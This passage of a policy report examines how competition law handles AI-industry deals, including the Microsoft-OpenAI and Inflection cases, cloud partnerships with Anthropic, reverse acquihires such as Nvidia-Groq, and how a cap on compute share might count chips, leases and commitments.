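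Governments could also keep a failing company alive until it finds another buyer. In an interview for Tech Policy Press' *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, Asad Ramzanali argued for debating the options before a crash. He agreed that few people would support just giving cash to a technology company, but thought other kinds of help might be possible. Loan guarantees would be one way to give the company more time, though there was a public backlash when OpenAI's finance chief mentioned them.

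## Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection: influence without a merger

Some of the closest relationships in AI began without an acquisition, so the 30% presumption never applied to them. A cloud company can buy a minority stake in an AI developer and become its main supplier of compute, or it can take over a start-up's staff and technology in a deal like Nvidia's with Groq. Microsoft did the first with OpenAI and the second with Inflection, a smaller developer, and Britain's CMA investigated both deals.

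British merger law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect another company's commercial policy. The next is de facto control, the ability to decide that policy without a majority of the votes. The highest is legal control, which usually means having a majority of the votes. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, a company can trigger a review by reaching any of these levels or by moving up from one to the next.

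### What the CMA found about Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) gives the fullest official account of the partnership. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and more in October 2024. This made it OpenAI's largest investor, but it had few formal rights. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial arm, and Microsoft had no seat on the board of either. Two early agreements let it appoint a director to the nonprofit, but it never did. But the CMA found in the companies' internal documents that Microsoft had used its position as largest funder to considerably influence OpenAI's commercial policy.

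Microsoft was also OpenAI's only supplier of compute until January 2025, while OpenAI's need for chips was growing very quickly. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could use this position to put significant pressure on OpenAI. The exclusive arrangement had also made it harder for OpenAI to work with some companies that used other clouds. The CMA removed most of the examples from the published text as commercially confidential.

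The third source of influence was a licence that gave Microsoft exclusive rights to use OpenAI's technology, apart from the rights OpenAI kept for itself and an exception for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most kinds of work. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, but the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI did make a deal to put ChatGPT on Apple's devices, but Microsoft seems to have been content with it.

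The CMA opened its inquiry because of events in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft got less than an hour's notice. It then hired Altman and offered jobs to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow, and most of the staff signed a petition threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board was replaced. The CMA thought he might not have returned without Microsoft's help. But OpenAI's staff had organised the petition, Microsoft barely spoke to the board, and its views on the new directors were not decisive. The agency called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver".

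During the CMA's inquiry, OpenAI at first said that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that hold. OpenAI was seeking looser terms by then, so it probably had a reason to stress its dependence, but the CMA found support for much of the new account in documents from both companies.

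In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high degree" of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control, because Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion from investors that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and had launched products aimed at Microsoft's business customers. In January 2025 Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to supply new compute in return for a right of first refusal, meaning that OpenAI had to offer it the work first. This allowed OpenAI to build data centres with SoftBank and Oracle. The CMA gave the change considerable weight, although Microsoft remained the only company that could host OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build on its models.

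### Why the finding had no effect

Material influence is enough for a British merger review, so the CMA could have examined the partnership's effect on competition if it had acted in time. It generally has four months from the completion of a deal, or from when the important facts become public, to refer it for an in-depth investigation. In 2019 CMA staff saw no reason to investigate because OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain. They reviewed the partnership again after the $10 billion investment in 2023 and concluded that Microsoft's influence had not changed since 2019. By the time of the inquiry, the CMA could act only if Microsoft had gone from material influence to de facto control.

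Microsoft therefore lost nothing by acknowledging in May 2024 that it had been able to influence OpenAI since 2019. The time limit protects companies from having old deals reopened, which is reasonable for most mergers. But it works badly when a company gains influence over a research laboratory with no products and the laboratory becomes one of the most important companies in its industry four years later.

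Germany's competition authority had reached a similar result in 2023. It thought that Microsoft had gained significant influence over OpenAI in 2019 but that OpenAI did too little business in Germany at the time for merger law to apply.

The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* reported that Joel Bamford, who ran mergers at the CMA, said the decision should not be read as giving the partnership "a clean bill of health". Critics linked the outcome to political pressure on the agency. The government had told regulators to do more for growth, then in January 2025 replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. The time limit gave the CMA a solid legal reason for its decision whatever the politics, although a more aggressive agency could perhaps have given more weight to the events of November 2023.

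### How the terms have changed

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shareholders and a stated public purpose. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake of about 27% at roughly $135 billion. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held slightly less but kept the power to appoint and remove directors, so it controlled the company even though Microsoft was the largest shareholder.

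| | March 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New compute | Microsoft has first refusal | OpenAI can buy anywhere, and commits to $250 billion more from Microsoft | Microsoft is the "primary" cloud partner |
| OpenAI's API | Microsoft's cloud only | Microsoft's cloud only, until AGI | Any cloud, though products normally reach Microsoft's first |
| Licence to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive, with exceptions | Exclusive until AGI, and runs to 2032 | Non-exclusive, and runs to 2032 |
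| Shared revenue | Both companies pay | OpenAI's payments last until AGI | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |

The October agreement included a private limit on compute. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared that AGI existed, its models would have to stay within compute thresholds. Microsoft said these were far larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so the limit had little immediate effect. The agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI without OpenAI, so OpenAI had evidently restricted Microsoft too.

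Microsoft (2026) announced the last set of changes in April. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, and in return it no longer had to pay a share of its revenue from reselling them. OpenAI could then sell through Amazon and other rivals.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to 25% by June 2026 and 24% by September, and the company did not explain the fall, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Payments from OpenAI were still growing. Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the three months to September, about 11% of its revenue, compared with $24.1 billion in the whole previous financial year. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, noted that this was more than Microsoft made that quarter from Xbox,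 from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices combined.

These payments cover both cloud services and shared revenue, and Microsoft does not report the two separately. Even if they were all for cloud services, OpenAI would need about six years at this rate to spend the $250 billion it promised in October 2025. OpenAI also has power over Microsoft because it is such a large customer. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, had revenue of $33.2 billion in the quarter, and OpenAI could account for as much as 30% of it, so treating OpenAI badly would be expensive for Microsoft.

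### Anthropic and Mistral

The CMA looked at three similar partnerships, in which Amazon and Google each invested in Anthropic and Microsoft made a small investment in the French developer Mistral.

| Deal | Decision | Did the CMA find influence or control? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No | Outside merger law |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Yes, over staff and technology | Reviewed and cleared |
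| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Left undecided | Outside merger law |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Outside merger law |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Yes, material influence since 2019 | Outside merger law |

The CMA did not have to decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, because the deal fell below the thresholds for review. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, and the two companies together did not supply 25% or more of any product or service in the UK. A developer can be among the most advanced in the world and still have little revenue in a particular country. Parliament has since added a test that can apply when one of the companies is very large by itself, even if the two do not compete.

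Google's stake in Anthropic took the form of loans that could convert into non-voting shares. Google supplied compute and sold Anthropic's models, but neither arrangement was exclusive. Under a side letter first signed in October 2022, Google also had the right to consult and advise Anthropic on significant business issues. Nobody had to report these rights, and the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* on Google records that the agency learned of them only in April 2024, while it was examining Amazon's deal. The CMA did not believe that Google had material influence over Anthropic.

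The CMA dropped its case on Microsoft's partnership with Mistral a day after formally opening it, according to its *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024). The reasoning mattered more than the outcome, and the law firm Weil describes it as a framework for such partnerships. The CMA now considers whether a developer depends on its partner for compute, distribution or future collaboration so heavily that the partner can influence its commercial policy. A partner can therefore gain influence through a contract without owning any shares.

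The CMA heard opposing views of these deals. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression group that joined a civil-society submission, argued that large technology companies had structured the deals carefully to avoid scrutiny and bring possible rivals under their control. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, replied that Amazon was taking a minority stake in a company that would remain separate and had not promised to deal only with Amazon. The terms the CMA reported for Google fit CCIA's description better, while Microsoft's terms with OpenAI before 2025 fit ARTICLE 19's better.

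### What the FTC's staff found

The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) is the most detailed American study of these partnerships. The FTC used its power to demand internal documents from companies without suing them, but the report's headline figures came from public statements and press reports.

| Partnership | Invested by the cloud company | Developer's promised spending on its cloud |
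|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. The Amazon figure leaves out any promise tied to the second half of Amazon's $8 billion. FTC staff called the arrangement circular spending, because much of the investment returns to the investor as revenue. One cloud company said publicly that separate teams had handled its investment and its cloud contract, but the staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the two as linked. Another cloud company noted that it was taking little risk because it could resell the data-centre capacity or use it itself if the developer ran out of money.

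The investors also received information that an ordinary supplier or shareholder would not. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Some saw revenue and customer figures. One cloud company said its partnership gave it a view of future demand for AI infrastructure, which helped it plan its chips and data centres. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other. In another, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before its partner had it.

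The staff did not say that any of this was illegal, and they stressed that they had studied only three partnerships and had not defined a market. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, describes the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain. Some of the terms have lapsed, including Microsoft's exclusive rights. The evidence that investors linked their money to cloud purchases is still useful, because anyone designing a limit on compute would have to decide whether to treat the investment and the cloud contract as one relationship.

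### The reverse acquihire

In an acquihire, a large company buys a start-up mainly for its employees. In a reverse acquihire, it hires the employees without buying the start-up. Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection became the model for later reverse acquihires.

Inflection had raised more than $1.5 billion, some of it from Microsoft, and had built a chatbot called Pi. The deal went roughly as follows:

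1. Microsoft offered jobs to the founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan and to most of their roughly 70 colleagues.
2. It agreed to pay Inflection a reported $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to its models, and about $30 million more for a promise not to sue over the hiring.
3. Inflection used the money to repay its investors with a modest profit.
4. What remained of Inflection appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI services to businesses.

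Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI. Inflection's investors had their money back and its staff had new jobs, much as if Microsoft had bought the company, but Microsoft owned none of its shares.

OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, which made a popular tool for writing software with AI, for about $3 billion. The sale fell through, reportedly because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would have given it access to Windsurf's as well. In a $2.4 billion deal in July 2025, Google then hired only Windsurf's chief executive, a co-founder and a few dozen researchers, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Within days, a start-up called Cognition bought the rest of the company, including its product and brand. If the reports are right, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI helped stop an acquisition by a company that Microsoft did not control.

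Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq in December 2025 was much larger and involved compute directly. Groq designed chips for running trained models, and investors had valued it at $6.9 billion three months earlier. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence and hired Groq's founder Jonathan Ross, its president and reportedly most of its staff. Groq kept its cloud service and put its finance chief in charge. The deal removed much of a competitor's ability to design new chips, although Groq can in theory still license the technology to others.

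### Why no merger filing followed

The Hart-Scott-Rodino filing rules cover large purchases of voting shares or assets, which do not include job offers. The agencies generally treat a patent licence as a purchase of assets only if it is exclusive even against the owner, and all three start-ups kept the right to use and license their technology. A deal with no reportable purchase does not require a filing at any price, so the $20 billion deal received no more formal review than a much smaller one would have.

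Minority investments can also fall outside the filing rules in other ways. Non-voting shares do not require a filing until the holder converts them into voting shares, and this exemption covers the Anthropic stakes that the FTC described. OpenAI's commercial arm was not a corporation before October 2025, and a buyer of part of a non-corporate business has to file only if it gains a right to at least half of the profits, or half of the assets if the business closes.

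The problem predates the AI partnerships. FTC staff cited an earlier study of five large technology companies, which completed 616 acquisitions between 2010 and 2019 without reporting them. Ninety-four of these were large enough that the companies would normally have had to file, but exemptions or other rules applied.

A company that does not have to file a merger notice can still be sued, because the Clayton Act applies to deals of any size. But the agencies lose the waiting period and the documents that come with a filing, and the hired staff have already moved by the time anyone investigates. A court cannot order engineers to return to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell a factory. It could cancel non-compete agreements or make the buyer share the licensed technology, but neither would reunite the original team.

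Nvidia's deal with Groq might not have met the numerical thresholds anyway. Groq's reported revenue target for 2025 was about $500 million, or roughly 0.3% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. If Nvidia had 65.5% of the market and Groq 0.3%, a merger would raise the HHI by only about 39 points (2 × 65.5 × 0.3), too few to trigger the presumption. The FTC would have had to argue that Groq was a future threat, which is much harder to prove than a market share.

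### Reviews of the Inflection deal

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger. UK merger law covers a business's "activities", not only its shares, and the CMA reasoned that Microsoft had acquired a team with its know-how and access to the technology it had built. In *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the CMA cleared the deal because it did not threaten a substantial loss of competition between the two companies. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few British users and had not kept a large audience. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI’s Partnership a Merger* that the CMA could investigate similar deals in future.

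The European Commission and Germany's competition authority also thought the deal amounted to a merger, but neither could review it. Inflection's sales were below the EU's thresholds, and the Commission closed its case after the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. Inflection did too little business in Germany for German merger law to apply.

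Brazil's competition authority ordered a review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection even though the deal was below the country's revenue thresholds. Vaithyanathan (2026) reports in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* that the authority used its discretionary power under Article 88(7) of the competition law because the deal had the economic substance of an ordinary acquisition. But in 2026 the same authority found that Google's deal with Character.AI, which also combined hiring with a licence, fell outside merger law. A discretionary power lets a regulator respond to unusual deals, but companies cannot easily predict when it will be used.

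### Do employees count as assets?

David Wong has argued that staff count as assets under US merger law. If so, a company that takes over a start-up's team has made an acquisition, whatever the contract is called.

The history of the Clayton Act gives this argument some support. The original Act of 1914 covered only purchases of shares, so companies bought their rivals' factories instead. In 1950 Congress extended the Act to purchases of "the whole or any part of the assets". Courts have since read "assets" broadly, and in 1960 a federal court applied the term to an exclusive licence to show old films on television. An AI laboratory's researchers are worth more than almost anything else it has, so a merger law that ignored them would overlook most of the company's value.

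The main objection to treating hiring as an acquisition is that a company doesn't own its employees. They can resign, and the Clayton Act was not written to govern who may hire them. If an engineer counted as an asset, recruiting five people from a competitor would be an acquisition and might require legal advice first. Workers would suffer too, since those with the most valuable skills would be the hardest to hire.

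A narrower rule could avoid most of this harm by applying only if the buyer pays the start-up, licenses its technology and hires a large part of its technical staff as part of one plan. Ordinary hiring would not be covered, because employers do not normally pay a recruit's previous employer. The rule would cover Inflection and Groq. Windsurf would be a harder case, because Google hired a small fraction of the staff, although it chose the people who mattered most. A buyer could try to avoid the rule by hiring people one at a time and paying them directly, but the start-up's investors would then get nothing and have little reason to cooperate.

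### What a cap based on control would miss

Vaithyanathan argues that merger law tests for control, while power over AI laboratories now comes from partial stakes, compute contracts and access to boards. From late 2023, authorities in four jurisdictions examined eight such deals and found that nearly all of them fell outside merger law. A cap on compute that used the same test would not cover these relationships either.

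Suppose a cap, applied to the end-2025 estimates, counts the chips a company owns plus those that any company it controls owns or rents. Microsoft controls neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, so only its own chips count. A wider test would add the chips OpenAI rented from other suppliers. Nobody has published the split between suppliers, so the last column gives the largest possible share by assuming that the developer rented all its chips elsewhere.

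| Cloud company | Developer | Share of world compute, control test | Largest share if the developer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic | 25% | 31% |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 17.5% | 26% |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 12.5% | 18% |

The wider test could lift Google above a 30% limit and Microsoft above 25%. But when a developer moves its work away from its investor, the investor's total would rise, because the investor's own chips already count and the newly rented ones would be added. Microsoft would therefore have moved closer to a cap when it allowed OpenAI to rent from Oracle, the kind of change that the CMA regarded as reducing Microsoft's influence.

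A fixed ownership threshold is easier to apply, but it can also miss the relationship. If Microsoft's stake were all in voting shares, it would have been above the 25% threshold in US banking law in October 2025 and below it by September 2026, although its licence and supply contract were the same as in April. The 20% threshold from the old spectrum cap would still cover it for now. Google's non-voting stake in Anthropic, about 14% in early 2025 according to court filings, would fall below both.

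Vaithyanathan's argument is weaker as a description of American merger law. The Clayton Act covers purchases of part of a company's shares, except those made solely for investment, even if the buyer doesn't gain control. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont, which owned 23% of General Motors and sold it paint and fabrics. The Court held that the stake had given du Pont an unfair advantage over other suppliers. The government had sued thirty years after du Pont bought the shares, so American courts aren't bound by a deadline like the CMA's four months. The ruling would be a strong precedent for an American case against a cloud company that had used a similar stake to win a developer's business.

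It would be harder to win such a case against Microsoft today. Since April 2026 OpenAI has been free to sell its models on any cloud, and it rents compute from several companies, although Vaithyanathan writes that its dependence "never resolved into independence". Investigations may have helped without leading to a case. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024 while regulators were looking at the partnership. OpenAI's ability to raise money elsewhere probably mattered more, and a weaker developer might not have been able to renegotiate.

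### The risk of catching ordinary investment

A test wide enough to find influence of this kind may also catch ordinary investment, as Vaithyanathan acknowledges. AI developers need more capital than most start-ups, and large technology companies are among the few investors that can provide it. If a small stake made an investor responsible for a developer's compute, some investors would stop investing. Nvidia and SoftBank invested in OpenAI in 2024, so a rule that counted every shareholder would add OpenAI's compute to the totals of several companies. Supply contracts raise the same problem, because many small companies rent all their computing from one cloud for convenience.

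Britain's experience suggests that a wider test can place only a modest burden on regulators and companies if it is applied case by case. The CMA dismissed the Mistral deal quickly and blocked none of the five deals. But the Microsoft inquiry lasted fifteen months, and regulators enforcing a percentage cap would need an answer much faster, since they would have to calculate a total for each company every year.

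One way to reduce the burden is to count a developer's compute only when a company has both a sizeable stake in the developer and a major contract to supply it. This would exclude pension funds that hold OpenAI shares but don't sell it compute, and ordinary cloud suppliers that own no shares in their customers. Microsoft would clearly have met both conditions before 2025. It may still meet them, because it holds about a quarter of OpenAI and has a $250 billion contract. Companies could still avoid the test by keeping their stake just below the threshold, so the regulator would need access to side letters like Google's and some discretion to count compute in those cases.

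In a reverse acquihire, the buyer hires the people directly, so there is no stake or supply contract to count. A cap that covered only mergers would therefore not apply to Nvidia's deal with Groq unless the law treated hiring as an acquisition. A holdings cap on chip sales would avoid that question, because any chips Nvidia sold using Groq's technology would count toward Nvidia's share.

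## Growth by building: how the largest owners gained share without acquisitions

The largest owners of compute have gained most of their share by buying chips and installing them in data centres, rather than through deals for another company's staff and technology, such as Microsoft's with Inflection and Nvidia's with Groq. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025.

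### Where the extra share came from

The world's stock of AI chips grew so fast that older holdings had little effect on the owners' shares. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and that the compute added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. Given a stock of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, these growth rates imply that the world had only 2 million to 3 million in early 2024. To reach 71% of the stock, the five companies must have bought roughly 72% of the compute added since then.

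Buying other companies contributed almost nothing. Epoch AI builds its figures from chip sales, so they would probably exclude chips that came with a takeover. But eight percentage points of the end-2025 total is 1.6 million H100e, nearly twice what CoreWeave owned, and none of the five bought a company with close to that many chips.

Google is the clearest case. Its in-house TPUs account for almost 4 million of its 5 million H100e, while the other four largest owners rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Google's other chips provide about 1 million H100e, roughly as much as Oracle has in total. Without TPUs, Google would presumably have bought more Nvidia chips, but it would have had to pay Nvidia's profit margin and compete with Microsoft and Meta for deliveries. Google still depends on outside factories to make the TPUs.

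Acquisitions played a minor part. Amazon's own chips come from Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip designer that it bought in 2015 for a reported $350 million. Annapurna owned no significant compute, so a cap on shares of compute would have allowed the purchase. Mint's *Alphabet swaps buybacks for data centers. Wall Street is getting nervous* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $56 billion on acquisitions and private shares in the first half of 2026. That was large relative to its capital spending of about $81 billion in the same period, but the private shares were mainly in Anthropic, which rents its chips, and the largest acquisition was Wiz, a security company.

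### Spending and commitments in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The table gives their plans for the whole year, with figures for four smaller spenders from *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), published by the German investor site aktiencheck.

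| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Oracle | $92.5 billion (year to May 2027) |
| SpaceX, including xAI | about $86 billion |
| CoreWeave | $38 billion |
| Nebius | $27 billion |

The five hyperscalers account for about 85% of this total. Their share of new AI chip purchases may differ, because the table leaves out Chinese companies and many smaller buyers and includes spending unrelated to AI. For instance, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion of spending in the third quarter, and some of SpaceX's spending is on rockets.

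The companies have also promised to spend far more in later years. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's tally for the five hyperscalers of $1.3 trillion for leases that have not started and $1.9 trillion for other orders. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of this, nearly eight times its total a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion. The totals include some spending outside data centres, such as hardware at Meta and content deals at Alphabet and Amazon.

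Commitments to future leases have grown especially quickly, from more than $700 billion in March (Bloomberg, *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases*, 2026) to $1.09 trillion by August (Reuters, *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*, 2026).

Capital spending figures leave out some of this building. In July Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast from about $190 billion to $175 billion without changing its building plans, because new accounting assumptions about how long data centres last had moved some leases into a category that does not count as capital spending. A regulator that tracked growth by reported spending would have wrongly concluded that building had slowed.

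### How a faster builder gains share

A company gains share whenever its capacity grows faster than everyone else's. Suppose it starts with a share *s* of the world's compute, its capacity multiplies by *a* each year, and the capacity of all other owners multiplies by *b*. After *t* years its share is

*s*·*a*ᵗ / (*s*·*a*ᵗ + (1 − *s*)·*b*ᵗ)

A company's share is its own capacity divided by the sum of its capacity and everyone else's. A company with 17%, about Microsoft's share, would reach 24.5% in three years if its capacity multiplied by 3.5 each year and the rest of the world's by 3. It would pass 30% late in the fifth year. A cap that covered only mergers would not apply at any point, whether it was modelled on the banks' 10% or on the 30% presumption.

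By the same formula, the hyperscalers' capacity must have grown about 23% a year relative to everyone else's for their joint share to rise from 63% to 71% in seven quarters. At that pace they would reach 80% in the spring of 2028 but 90% only in 2032, because the same growth advantage adds fewer points as their share rises.

When chips are scarce, the two growth rates depend on each other, though the formula treats them as independent. If a company books a larger part of next year's output, its own growth rises and its rivals' growth falls. The calculation can instead start from the world total. If the total triples in a year and the company with a 17% share takes a quarter of the new chips, its share becomes 17% × ⅓ + 25% × ⅔, or 22.3%. About three-quarters of its new share comes from that year's deliveries, so orders placed a year or two ahead can matter more than all the chips it owns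 today.

### What US monopoly law allows

The main US law on monopolies, section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, does not prevent this kind of growth either. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966) that a company breaks the law only if it has monopoly power and got or kept it wilfully, not through a "superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". A company can lawfully win 90% of a market because customers prefer its product, but it breaks the law if it protects that position by shutting rivals out.

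In August 2024, a federal judge ruled that Google had broken the law by paying Apple and others billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default. Google handled about 90% of US searches. The judge accepted that it had built the best search engine, but found that the payments kept rivals from reaching enough users to improve theirs.

No owner of compute is close to a monopoly. Courts rarely find monopoly power below a 50% share and often expect 70% or more. Google owns about 25% of the world's compute, and the company in the example above would need a little over ten years to get from 17% to 50%. The five hyperscalers' combined 71% share would not help a plaintiff, because courts assess each company separately under section 2 unless the companies have conspired. Nvidia, with about 65% of the compute shipped, is a more plausible target.

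Courts were once more suspicious of rapid building. In the 1945 case against Alcoa, which made more than 90% of America's new aluminium, a federal appeals court held that the company had kept its monopoly illegally, partly by expanding ahead of demand, leaving newcomers no opening. If judges still applied that reasoning broadly, a dominant cloud company that ordered chips years in advance might face antitrust liability.

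Later decisions have mostly gone the other way. In 1980 the FTC dismissed a complaint against DuPont, which had built enough capacity to take most of the future growth in the market for a white pigment. During the expansion, its market share rose from about 30% to just over 40%. DuPont had a cheaper process than its rivals, and the FTC thought the expansion was a reasonable response to low costs and expected demand.

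The law on buying up inputs is just as hard on plaintiffs. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill accused Weyerhaeuser, a much larger competitor, of bidding up log prices to drive it out of business. The Supreme Court required the sawmill to show that the high bids made Weyerhaeuser lose money on its lumber and that Weyerhaeuser would probably recover the losses later. An AI developer that accused a hyperscaler of hoarding chips would have to prove much the same. It would struggle against Alphabet, which had $567.7 billion of customer contracts still to fulfil at the end of September (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

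Contracts that stop a supplier or customer from dealing with rivals are easier to challenge. One example was Microsoft's former right to be OpenAI's only supplier of compute, although a plaintiff would still have had to show that Microsoft had monopoly power.

### Orders, leases and power contracts

In practice, US merger law treats advance purchases of chips as organic growth. The Clayton Act covers purchases of "assets", but the filing rules exempt goods bought in the ordinary course of business, so a company can order $50 billion of new chips without telling the antitrust agencies. If it bought a competitor's working data centre for the same price, it would normally have to notify them.

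That distinction makes sense if the order pays for chips that nobody would otherwise have made. *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (Axios, 2026) describes a Morgan Stanley study that found evidence of this. Suppliers and data-centre developers borrow against the hyperscalers' promises and use the money to build before the hyperscalers pay anything. But an order can also move a company up the queue for a fixed output of chips. The buyer then takes capacity its rivals would have had, much as it would by buying one of them. The two kinds of order look the same in a company's accounts.

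Advance orders raise a timing problem for a holdings cap too. Rijo reports that Alphabet has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, which would not count toward a cap on chips owned until the chips arrived. Similarly, options to buy shares counted toward the old spectrum cap only once they were exercised. A regulator that waited for delivery could face a company that was far over the limit and contractually bound to buy more. If the regulator counted orders instead, a company could exceed the cap because of orders it later cancelled.

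A company that rents a data centre usually installs its own chips, so a cap measured in H100e would count them as the tenant's. Most of the $1.3 trillion of future leases are probably of this kind. But when a company rents computing from a cloud provider, the provider owns the chips. Meta has a five-year, $12 billion contract with Nebius, and Microsoft has a $9.7 billion contract with IREN, another new cloud company, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs IREN vs NBIS*. Epoch AI's method would assign that compute to Nebius and IREN, though Meta and Microsoft have the first right to use it.

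Several newer arrangements fall between owning and renting:

- Meta has committed to pay 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease them when they open in 2028 and 2029, according to Fitzgerald. A 20% stake would have counted under the old spectrum rules but falls below the 25% test in banking law.
- Alphabet holds a minority stake in Crux AI, a venture with the investment firm Blackstone that has promised to spend $16.8 billion with Google Cloud. In return Alphabet has offered up to $10 billion in guarantees for Crux's data centres and power, El Espectador's *Alphabet alerta sobre riesgos de la IA mientras aumentan sus compromisos financieros* reports.
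- Some customers that bought TPU systems from Google can return them at a preset price, which could cost Google up to $6.6 billion. The customers own the chips, but Google bears some of the risk that they lose value.

In all, Alphabet has promised up to $98.5 billion to cover other companies' data centres and power equipment if certain things go wrong. These guarantees make it easier for them to borrow and build, and may give Alphabet influence over capacity it does not own. A guarantee alone is weak evidence of control, since banks often guarantee projects. The evidence is stronger when the guarantor also supplies the chips and owns part of the venture, as Alphabet does with Crux.

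Power contracts can be harder to replace than chips. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, a survey of projects announced in 2025, mentions two data centres in Silicon Valley that stood idle because local utilities could not connect them to the grid. Alphabet's guarantees for energy equipment more than doubled in one quarter, to $16.2 billion, and now run to 2049. A cap on compute would not count electricity, so if grid connections are the scarce resource in a region, a company could hold rivals back there while its share of the world's chips stayed modest.

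### The AI labs' own building

The companies that train frontier models have expanded mostly by renting. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used about 17 times as much compute at the end of 2025 as two years earlier, and that it has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, also according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic has agreed to spend $114.5 billion with Google Cloud through 2033, Mint reports, and is buying TPUs as well as renting them.

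None of this growth required a lab to buy another company, and a cap on owned compute would cover little of it. Such a cap could cover more in the future, because both labs are reportedly interested in owning more of their hardware.

SpaceX, which bought xAI, is the exception among the leading labs' owners because it builds on a scale close to the hyperscalers'. It plans to invest about $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, with the 2027 money going to its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The 2027 figure is more than any hyperscaler planned to spend in 2026. SpaceX has also become a cloud company, renting some of its capacity to competitors, including Google, the largest owner of compute, and Anthropic, which agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year.

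### Does exempting growth add supply?

The economic case for exempting growth by building is that it creates capacity, while a merger only transfers it. If Microsoft bought Oracle, it would own 4.5 million of the existing 20 million H100e, or 22.5%. If it instead installed another million chips of H100 strength, it would own 21.4% of 21 million, and Oracle would remain a competitor. Microsoft's share would be almost the same, but customers would be better off in the second case. A cap that treated both alike would also discourage the companies best able to pay for new data centres from building them.

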